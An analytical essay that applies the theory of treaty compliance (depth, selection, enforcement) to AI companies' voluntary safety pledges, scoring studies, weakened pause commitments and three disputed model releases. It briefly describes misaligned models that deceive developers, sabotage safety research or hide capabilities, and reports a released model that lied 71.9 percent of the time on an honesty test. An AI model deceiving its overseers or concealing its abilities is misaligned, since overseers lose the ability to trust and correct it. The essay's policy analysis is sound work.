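# Whether the theory of treaty compliance applies to companies' AI safety pledges

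## What does compliance theory say about states?

Compliance theory is the branch of international relations that tries to explain why states keep the treaties they sign. Most scholars in the field agree that states keep most of their treaties. They disagree about what this proves, since a state can have a perfect record by signing only treaties that require what it was going to do anyway. AI companies have recently made public safety promises that no law required, and the same doubt applies to any good record they can show. The doubt could be stronger or weaker for companies, which answer to customers, investors, courts and regulators, and can lose their market position to rivals that promised nothing. Scholars developed the theory with governments in mind, so it makes sense to examine first how well it holds for them.

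### The managerial school

In the early 1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists argued that treaties work a good deal better than the pessimists in their field had supposed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, called this group the managerial school and reduced its position to four claims:

1. States generally keep their treaties.
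2. They do so although nobody pays much attention to enforcement.
3. When a state falls short, the other parties do better to treat the lapse as a problem to manage than as an offense to punish.
4. Better management, rather than stronger enforcement, is the way to more ambitious treaties in future.

This is the critics' summary, and it is a little unfair on the first claim. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), one of the texts the critics had in view, held that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. Iraq, for example, is hard to score because it respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait. The paper instead assumed that states tend to comply and gave reasons for finding this plausible. Officials are short of time, so a bureaucracy follows the rule by default rather than repeatedly recalculating its interests. Governments mostly feel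 bound by law. And a state can't be bound without its consent, so it spends years shaping a treaty until the text more or less fits its interests. This last reason is very close to what the critics argued three years later, because if states write treaties to suit themselves, their compliance is not very surprising.

Breaches still happen, and Chayes and Chayes traced most of them to three causes other than bad faith. The first is ambiguity. The 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles required each superpower to place its early-warning radars along the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union put some of them as far as 400 kilometers from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the edge. The second is limited capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half the members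 had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. The third is time and changed circumstances. A treaty that requires a country to rebuild part of its economy takes years to carry out, so a state that is willing to comply can appear to be cheating if it is judged partway through.

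If those are the causes of noncompliance, punishment will mostly not help. The school recommended clearer procedures for settling disputes, money and expertise for states that lack them, and above all transparency, so that each party can see what the others are doing. Political scientist Oran Young, a member of the group, wrote that arrangements built on enforcement are of little use in international society. Ronald Mitchell, another member, pointed out that when a state retaliates by breaking the treaty too, it hurts the innocent parties along with the guilty one. Chayes and Chayes thought the right standard was whether the parties can keep violations at a level they find acceptable, rather than perfect compliance. Speed limits on American highways, for example, work even though drivers go perhaps ten miles an hour over them and the police let them.

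### The orchestra and the selection problem

Downs and colleagues accepted most of the facts but rejected the conclusion drawn from them. They described a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the program, she can't tell from the number of mistakes whether the cuts did any harm.

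States choose which treaties to join, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect the parties to break. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean that states keep any treaty without enforcement, or that they sign only treaties that need none. The compliance rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. This is the selection problem, and it weakens the managerial school's fourth claim more than its first. Even if every treaty now in force works smoothly without punishment, a much more demanding one might not.

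Downs and colleagues proposed depth as a measure of a treaty's difficulty. In principle, depth is the share a treaty captures of the benefits that perfect cooperation on the subject would bring. Since no one knows what the ideal treaty would look like, they used a more practical definition, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. What states would have done can't be observed either, so they suggested two rough estimates of it, the state of affairs when the parties signed or a projection of the trend in the years before.

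The choice of baseline can matter a lot. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant, its emissions are growing by 5 units a year, and it signs a treaty to stay at 100 for four years. The treaty has no depth measured against emissions on the day of signing, but by the end it has a depth of 20 units measured against the trend. If emissions had been falling by 5 units a year, the same promise would have had negative depth against the trend, because the limit would have been higher than what the country was already on course to emit. Downs and colleagues admitted that both estimates are crude, and that their measure will make a treaty look shallow in fields where there was never much to gain from cooperation.

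### A model with two tariffs

So far this shows only that good compliance figures *could* mislead. To argue that they do, Downs and colleagues needed to explain why states would avoid deep treaties, and they took their explanation from game theory.

Some treaties solve coordination problems. Once governments have agreed on a procedure for emergencies at sea or transfers between banks, none gains by using a different one, so they follow it without being threatened. Other treaties deal with mixed-motive games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which all gain if all cooperate but each gains more by defecting while the others cooperate. Tariffs are another example, at least as politicians experience them, because a government wins support at home by protecting domestic producers and loses support when foreign tariffs hurt its exporters.

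The model has two states, A and B, which play this game repeatedly. Without a treaty, each sets a tariff of 100 percent, and neither can do better by changing its tariff alone. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount. As the cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying.

This is because both states start with tariffs of 100 percent, the level each prefers for itself. A small cut to its own tariff hurts A very little, while B's cut helps A's exporters from the first percentage point, so a shallow treaty is nearly pure gain for both. Each further cut to A's tariff hurts A more than the last, so A has more and more to gain from cheating by raising its tariff again.

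An appendix to the article contains the algebra. If *p* and *q* are the changes in A's and B's tariffs from the level without a treaty, A's payoff near that level is approximately *aq* + *bp*² + *cpq* + *dq*², where *a* and *b* are negative and *c* is positive. If both sides cut by *x*, A's benefit from the treaty is |*a*|*x* plus a term in *x*². If A then sets the tariff that is best for it while B complies, A gains a further |*b*|(1 − *k*)²*x*², where *k* = *c*/2|*b*| and lies between 0 and 1. Doubling a small cut therefore roughly doubles A's benefit from the treaty but quadruples its gain from breaking it.

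The threat of punishment can offset that temptation. In the model, if either side cheats, both return to the 100 percent tariff for a set number of periods. The cheater makes a one-off gain, *T*, but loses the treaty's per-period benefit, *G*, in every period of punishment. Later losses matter less than present ones, so the model multiplies them by a discount factor of 0.95 for each period of delay, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. The total loss is therefore 0.95*G* for one period of punishment, 0.95*G* + 0.9025*G* (about 1.85*G*) for two, and (0.95/0.05)*G*, or 19*G*, for punishment without end. The treaty holds as long as this loss is at least as large as *T*.

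With the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose, it takes two periods of punishment to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Even endless punishment cannot support a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. Beyond that point, one period of cheating is worth more than nineteen periods of cooperation, so no threat of this kind will make the parties comply, however much both would gain from complying.

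The figure of 37.19 depends on the chosen payoffs and on how patient the parties are, so it isn't an estimate of how far any real pair of countries could go. With a discount factor of 0.8, for example, a country punished forever would lose only 4*G*, and the ceiling would be lower. Even with different numbers, a deeper treaty needs heavier punishment to support it.

The model also applies regardless of who imposes the penalty, whether an international court, a trading partner acting alone, a domestic judge, or a rival who links the matter to some other negotiation. Fairness isn't part of the model either, so a penalty that fully compensates the victim may still be too small to deter cheating if the cheater gained more than the victim lost.

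States could gain more by agreeing on heavier penalties, but Downs and colleagues thought politicians had good reasons of their own not to. A leader knows that a recession will come at some point, that threatened industries will then pay well for protection, and that every other leader is in the same position. So leaders settle on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they most need to. This serves the leaders better than it serves the consumers who elect them.

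### What the treaties show

Nobody can observe a government's payoffs directly, so Downs and colleagues used an indirect test. If enforcement doesn't matter, there should be many treaties under which states sharply changed course without a threat of enforcement. They examined the arms control agreements the United States had made since 1945 and found few. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had begun. Both could keep adding missiles to submarines. SALT II required significant cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 percent by 1985. Including cruise missiles, the permitted total of nuclear weapons rose by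 50 to 70 percent.

The Montreal Protocol looks deeper, with its large cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, but most of the cuts came before the parties ratified it. Downs and colleagues cited work by the economists Scott Barrett, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who suspected that the treaty largely wrote down what polluters were already prepared to do. Downs (1998) added in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the big American producers had quickly developed substitutes, which gave firms like DuPont a strong motive to lobby for the treaty. Chayes and Chayes told the same history as a managerial success, in which a 1985 convention with no substantive obligations was followed by agreements on a 50 percent cut in 1987 and a full phaseout in 1990. Both accounts are accurate, but if substitutes explain the tightening as well as the compliance,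 the ozone case is poor evidence for any theory of how to make states comply.

Trade and European integration are more informative cases, because their obligations grew over decades and enforcement grew with them. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The negotiators who lowered trade barriers in the Uruguay Round also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. A panel must finish within eighteen months, and the complaining state automatically gets authority to retaliate if the offender neither stops nor pays compensation. Likewise, the governments that deepened European integration in the Maastricht Treaty gave the European Court of Justice more power to monitor and punish defections. The trouble these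 governments took to strengthen enforcement suggests that it is useful.

There is also statistical evidence for the enforcement school, which holds that deep commitments last only if states lose more by breaking them than by keeping them. Downs reviewed fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction or procedure. Downs measured an agreement's depth by how much behavior had changed since signing, and the correlation between depth and level of enforcement was 0.74. This is suggestive, but it is weaker than it looks, because the measure credits an agreement with changes that would have happened anyway. The correlation also can't show whether states demand enforcement before they will accept a deep agreement, or whether enforcement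 makes an ordinary agreement change behavior more. Either explanation would suit the enforcement school.

Downs and colleagues then examined whether the breaches themselves were really accidents. Selection should distort the breaches less than it distorts the treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, was the most ambitious arms agreement of its time and had the most compliance problems. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent over its announced size. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, such as "naval base," but that doesn't explain the oversized ships. Under GATT, domestic producers wanted protection, so the European Community subsidized oilseed processing, the United States limited sugar imports, and Japan limited beef and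 citrus imports. Hardly anyone claimed to have misunderstood the rules.

Mitchell's favorite example is a 1954 treaty that limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea. For over twenty years, tankers exceeded the limit many times over. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and nearly every owner installed them despite the expense. Managerial writers credit transparency, since an inspector can check for a tank far more easily than for a discharge in mid-ocean. But a port could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Transparency and punishment worked together, so the case doesn't show how well either would have worked alone.

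Downs further criticized the managerial school's explanations for noncompliance. Negotiators often make a text ambiguous on purpose so that they can announce an agreement they couldn't otherwise reach. Capacity is also partly a choice, since a government decides how many inspectors to hire. And if breaches bring in money and expertise, some states will learn that a breach is nothing to worry about. Downs was equally unimpressed by the observation that states rarely punish each other. An effective threat doesn't have to be carried out, so rare punishment is as consistent with enforcement working perfectly as it is with enforcement being irrelevant.

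Downs and colleagues conceded that three arms treaties don't fit their theory, because all three were deep but had no enforcement provisions. The Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces treaty (INF) eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe, the treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) cut armies dramatically, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. They argued that the Soviet political system that built those arsenals was gone, so its behavior was no longer a valid baseline for measuring the treaties' depth, just as Germany's wartime behavior would not be a valid baseline for measuring the depth of NATO.

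This is the weakest passage in the article. The Soviet Union signed all three treaties before it collapsed, and it signed the INF treaty four years before. New leaders with new aims may well explain why it signed, but if an analyst can change the baseline whenever a deep, unenforced treaty turns up, no such treaty can count against the theory. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai reads the article to mean that each superpower expected the other to retaliate against any dramatic defection, whatever the treaty text provided. This reading defends the article more convincingly, because it means the arms treaties did have enforcement, though it was unwritten. But unwritten threats are hard to observe, so the theory is hard to refute if its defenders can appeal to them.

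### Compliance, effectiveness and the treaty as a filter

Managerial writers could reasonably reply that a shallow treaty may lead to a deep one, as states get used to working together and learn what they want. Downs looked for this effect among the same fifty agreements. He found fourteen that began as managerial writers recommend, with wide membership and soft obligations, and seven that began with few members and strict obligations and admitted more members later. The strict agreements had reached significantly greater depth, even after he allowed for their size, and had expanded their membership by an average of 308 percent. Nearly a third of the soft ones appeared to have achieved nothing. Twenty-one agreements are too few to settle much, but the results put the burden of proof on those who say that depth will come with time.

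Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, set aside the argument over compliance rates and distinguished compliance from effectiveness, which the debate had tended to confuse. Compliance means that behavior matches a rule, while effectiveness is the degree to which the rule changes behavior in the way its makers wanted. Either can exist without the other. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance looked nearly perfect, but, as Chayes and Chayes noted, the whale population crashed. Even the compliance turned out to be doubtful, because the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its figures. After 1991, the former Soviet states fully met many of their environmental obligations because their factories had closed.

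Raustiala's distinction supports the depth critique, since it explains how a treaty can have perfect compliance and no effect. It also implies that a poor record doesn't prove failure, because a demanding rule that half the parties break may change more behavior than an easy rule that everyone keeps. Ranking treaties by compliance rate therefore tends to favor the ones that required least.

The literature has one careful attempt to test whether signing a treaty changes a state's behavior, and scholars dispute whether it succeeded. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty commits a state to leave its current account unrestricted, which means that residents may freely buy foreign currency to pay for imports and similar transactions. The IMF neither rewards states for signing nor punishes them for staying out. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons reported that signatories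 were up to 27 percent less likely than non-signatories to impose restrictions, after controlling for economic conditions. She attributed the difference to reputation, arguing that signing raises investors' expectations and that a government harms its reputation if it disappoints them.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data, on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, to ask whether signing had caused compliance. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug, because signatories differ from non-signatories before they sign. About four years before signature, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. Once she allowed for economic conditions, their behavior in those years was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. This fits the IMF's practice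 of urging countries to remove their restrictions before signing.

Controlling for measurable differences doesn't remove the difficulty, because some influences, such as a government's real commitment to open markets, can't be measured. Von Stein therefore jointly estimated equations for whether a state signs, whether a signatory restricts, and whether a non-signatory restricts, allowing the unmeasured influences on signing and restricting to be correlated. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, which means that unmeasured influences that made states more likely to sign also tended to keep them from imposing restrictions. After she accounted for this, selection explained between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the ordinary method attributes to the treaty. A state in its first year without restrictions was still 13 percent less likely to bring them back if it had signed, but from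 the second year on, signing made almost no difference.

Jana von Stein's "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?" (2005) concludes that Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement works as a screen. Preparing to sign is demanding enough that only governments that intend to comply will do it, so investors can learn something from who has signed. Such a treaty is useful, but it doesn't keep states complying when they would otherwise stop. If the conditions that led a state to sign change, its signature gives investors little protection.

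Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection bias is a real problem but disputed nearly everything else. They objected that von Stein's method rests on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, and that selection explains little of the gap between her results and the earlier ones. They also argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening is not evidence against constraint. They are surely right on this last point, and von Stein's own 13 percent is an example. How much treaties constrain is still disputed, and the answer for one article of one monetary treaty may be a poor guide to the rest. It is more certain that crediting a commitment with a party's good behavior requires looking at what the party was doing in the years before it signed.

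### What the argument assumes about the parties

The claim that compliance rates are misleading assumes only that parties choose their commitments. The further claim that deep commitments need enforcement rests on many more assumptions, most of them so natural for states that the literature seldom spells them out. Applying the theory to firms would require checking each of these assumptions.

- The parties choose what they sign. No one can bind a state without its consent, and each state bargains over the text before it accepts.
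- Each party behaves as a single player with settled aims. The tariff model gives a whole government one set of payoffs, although Downs and colleagues knew that leaders and voters want different things.
- The game has mixed motives. Each party does better by defecting while the others cooperate, and all do worse if all defect. If the real problem is one of coordination, a treaty can be as deep as anyone likes and still need no threats.
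- Each party suffers when another defects. This gives it a reason to want the treaty in the first place, and a reason to punish.
- Everyone who matters has signed. The tariff model has two states, and both are inside. Downs noted that where the benefit is a public good such as clean air, states can enjoy it without contributing, and that the will to punish weakens as the number of members grows.
- The parties expect to deal with one another indefinitely, and they care about the future. A discount factor of 0.95 describes a patient player that doesn't fear going out of business.
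- The parties can detect a breach and tell it from an honest mistake. Where the information is poor, Downs argued, they should wait for stronger evidence before they retaliate, and then retaliate harder.
- Somebody is able and willing to make a breach cost more than it brings in.
- The text stays put. Treaties do change, through amendment, interpretation and withdrawal, but a state can't quietly rewrite its own obligations and then comply with the new version.
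- Each party's past is steady enough to serve as a baseline. Without one, nobody can estimate what the party would have done if it had promised nothing, and depth has no measure.

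## What have AI companies pledged, and have they kept to it?

The depth critique warns against reading much into a good record of compliance. As far as outsiders can tell, AI companies don't have such a record. In the most careful count so far, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found public evidence that companies were doing about half of what they had promised. Several companies have also rewritten the promises that would have been most burdensome to keep.

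### The pledges

In July 2023, the White House announced a first set of pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024. All 16 accepted the same eight commitments. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, partly with outside testers, and to share what they learned with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run a copy, and to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The other commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

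The July text covered only models more powerful than any then released, and the September text only those more powerful than the signer's own best. A company could therefore sign without promising anything about the products it was already selling.

The British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of pledges at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including most of the big American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. Four more had signed by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and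 explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. As written, this is a deep commitment, because it could require a company to abandon a product that its rivals go on to sell. The text allowed companies to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change in public.

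The frameworks contain the most detailed pledges. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, before any government asked for one. A typical framework names a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for them and add safeguards when a model comes close to having them. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with what it calls High capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized." OpenAI wrote that sentence alone and decides what is sufficient, whereas a state negotiating a treaty needs the other parties to agree to its wording.

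### Half marks on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the text. For each indicator, a company got one point if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it was doing what the excerpt required, and none otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For instance, it isn't obvious what a company must do to be "advancing privacy."

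Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53.3 percent and a median of 50. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The discrepancy is larger for the commitment to secure model weights, where the average is 17 percent in the abstract but 22.9 percent in the results section. Only the lower figure fits the other details. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, meeting two of the three indicators each, so the two remaining companies, Amazon and Google, must have met one each. Across all 16 companies, that is 8 indicators met out of a possible 48, or 17 percent.

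Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, while other companies averaged 40.7 percent. These are nearly the same finding, since the Forum's six members are all the July signatories except Inflection. Despite signing in July, Inflection scored 36.7 percent, the same as Stability AI and Scale AI.

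The July signatories had slightly longer to publish evidence, but every company in both groups had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that the July group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, this is the selection problem again. Von Stein found that states about to sign the IMF's Article VIII already behaved like members, and the White House may likewise have begun with companies that already tested their models for dangerous abilities.

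The scores don't show whether the pledges changed companies' behavior, because they have no baseline. The researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, at least six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing before it made its pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report how their conduct differs from what it would have been without the commitment. Downs and colleagues needed the same information to measure the depth of a treaty, and nobody has it for AI companies either.

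The scores on individual items are more revealing than the averages. The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images scored highest, at 92.2 percent. Fourteen companies got full marks, but many of them had nothing to label because they made no models that produce sound or images. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which any company with a good model wants its customers to know. All sixteen also belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body.

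Companies scored much lower on the more demanding promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every risk on the White House's list. Only Google and Inflection had given their trust and safety teams enough authority to earn the point. Only Anthropic described a program to detect threats from its own staff.

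As the depth critique predicts, companies did well where a promise required nothing extra of them or where they had a commercial reason to keep it anyway. The commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws is an exception. It scored only 34.4 percent, and eight companies scored zero on it, even though such rewards are common in the software industry and companies that offer them have good reason to advertise it. So some of the failures are probably due more to neglect than to the burden of keeping the promise.

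### What a score based on disclosure can show

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights very well and not disclose how, since a detailed description would help a thief. The figure of 17 percent therefore reflects how little the companies disclose more than how poorly they protect their weights.

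The method can also produce scores that are too generous. Wang and colleagues used only what each company published about itself and excluded journalism, leaks and outside analysis. They gave credit for a step toward meeting a pledge even when the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The scores could therefore be too low or too high by an amount nobody can determine.

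A few commitments, however, consist mostly of making something public, such as a report or a reward for finding bugs, so low scores on them come close to being evidence of a breach. The results also broadly agree with an earlier check by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä in *MIT Technology Review*. She asked the seven July signatories what they had done after one year, and six answered. She found progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report problems.

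### What the safety frameworks contain

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. METR's comparison lists the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and what their frameworks include. Ten of the twelve are among the sixteen original signatories.

| What the company had done by December 2025 | Number of original signatories |
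|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 16 |
| Published a framework | 10 |
| Published one with capability thresholds and conditions for holding back a release | 8 |
| Published one that also has conditions for halting development | 6 |

The six companies with no framework on METR's list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. METR may have left out documents that it didn't regard as frameworks, so the count of six could be slightly too high. Even so, the promise to publish was very easy to keep, since a company only had to write a document and put it on its website. If parties sign only what they were going to do anyway, nearly all sixteen companies should have published a framework.

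The frameworks also differ in what they leave out. All twelve explain how the company may update the document. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when the company would hold back a release, and eight specify when it would halt development. Only seven commit the company to tests that try to draw out everything a model can do. Without such tests, a company can find that its model is below a threshold simply by testing less thoroughly.

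Researchers who graded the same twelve documents were harsher. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The researchers acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but calculated that a company could reach 54 percent by adopting the best practices already found among the twelve. A typical company could therefore triple its score with existing practices, so most frameworks seem to be thin more because of companies' choices than because of limits in the science.

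These percentages are scores for what the companies promised, not for whether they did it. The same researchers found that much of the wording is too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept to it, so pledges worded that way have no compliance rate.

### Pledges that changed before they were tested

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material up to June 3, 2026 and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. WBUR, an American public radio station, covered the study in July 2026 under the headline *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

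Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) each got a D-. Mistral, the American company xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek all failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI.

Most importantly, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger lines. Anthropic, for example, gave up its commitment in February 2026, and some companies had made theirs depend on what competitors do. The institute's panel called this moving the goalposts and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The companies' leaders were meanwhile speaking in favor of a pause, but none offered to go first. They supported one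 only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once on terms that everyone could verify.

Readers have reason to treat the grades with caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panelists share its worries. Panelists also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes companies that release their models for anyone to download, since their customers can add whatever safeguards they need. The grades also measure conduct against the panel's idea of good practice, which may be quite different from what a company promised. DeepSeek, for example, could fail without breaking a promise, because it didn't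 sign the Seoul commitments and has no framework.

The companies withdrew or qualified a promise to pause. This finding doesn't depend much on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare an old framework with a new one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went beyond it when he said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems even when it is demonstrably unsafe.

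Companies have also backed out of pledges by revising them. A company that promises to pause at a certain point breaks its pledge if it reaches that point and carries on, but not if it deletes the promise first. If it then follows the new text, its compliance is perfect, and a table of compliance rates would not show that the old promise had existed. Anthropic gave up a central promise and still came top of the index.

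### Three disputed releases

Where someone does accuse a company of a breach, treaty theory offers competing explanations. Chayes and Chayes put most breaches down to ambiguity, limited capacity or changed circumstances, while Downs and colleagues suspected that many parties gained by cheating. These explanations can be compared using three accusations made by the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the accusations alongside the companies' replies. A watchdog picks the cases that look worst, so these three can't show how common breaches are, but they may show why breaches happen.

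#### OpenAI and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity and that it was activating the associated safeguards. It added that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

The Midas Project argued that a High rating also required safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. It said these safeguards were missing and accused OpenAI of breaking California law, which had begun to require large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous." OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only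 if the model can also act on its own over long periods.

Two outside commentators who examined the text, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that it wasn't ambiguous. If they are right, this isn't a standard managerial case, in which a rule turns out to be badly drafted when it is first applied. Even if the text was ambiguous, OpenAI can't blame the need for agreement, as treaty negotiators can, because it had no other party to agree with. It also announced its interpretation in the report that accompanied the product.

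Capacity is also relevant because, as Gallagher pointed out, OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure whether a model can act on its own over long periods. That may well be true, since such tests are hard to design. On OpenAI's reading, though, the safeguards depend on a condition that the company can't reliably detect. OpenAI had dealt with the same kind of uncertainty in cybersecurity by assuming the worst and rating the model High. It could have done the same for autonomy, and neither ambiguity nor incapacity easily explains why it didn't. Doing so would have meant more safeguards and possibly a later launch.

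In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for models it uses on a large scale inside the company. If the earlier problem was an honest drafting mistake, OpenAI should have been able to fix it.

#### xAI and the honesty threshold

The case against xAI is the clearest of the three because xAI had committed to a numerical limit. It missed the Seoul deadline, by which it had published only a draft made up largely of placeholders, but it released a fuller framework in August 2025. According to Gallagher, the framework barred xAI from deploying any model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test.

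xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answered that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that take actions than with models that only chat. Changed circumstances can't explain much in a single week. Nor can a lack of capacity to test, given that the score was available. Perhaps xAI couldn't yet train a more honest model, but the framework, as Gallagher describes it, already covers that situation by requiring the company not to release the model. Self-interest is the simplest explanation.

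Gallagher doesn't consider the possible defense that xAI didn't break its pledge because its framework hardly committed it to anything. The passage METR quotes describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize," and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. But METR lists xAI among the nine companies with conditions for holding back a release, so careful readers disagree about what the framework requires.

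The threshold was precise enough to catch a breach, but it was also very lenient. A model that lies in 49 percent of cases would pass, and xAI later released one with that score, Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher calls the 49 percent an "honesty rate," but she also says the model came in just under the limit, which fits only if the figure counts lies. It is unknown whether xAI improved the model to meet the threshold or would have reached that score anyway.

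#### Google and the unannounced model

Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems, on February 12, 2026. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." The Midas Project asked where the evaluations for this update were.

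A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had also run extra evaluations, and that these showed the update could safely go out. The following week it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published separate safety documentation for that model. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that users had therefore used a frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

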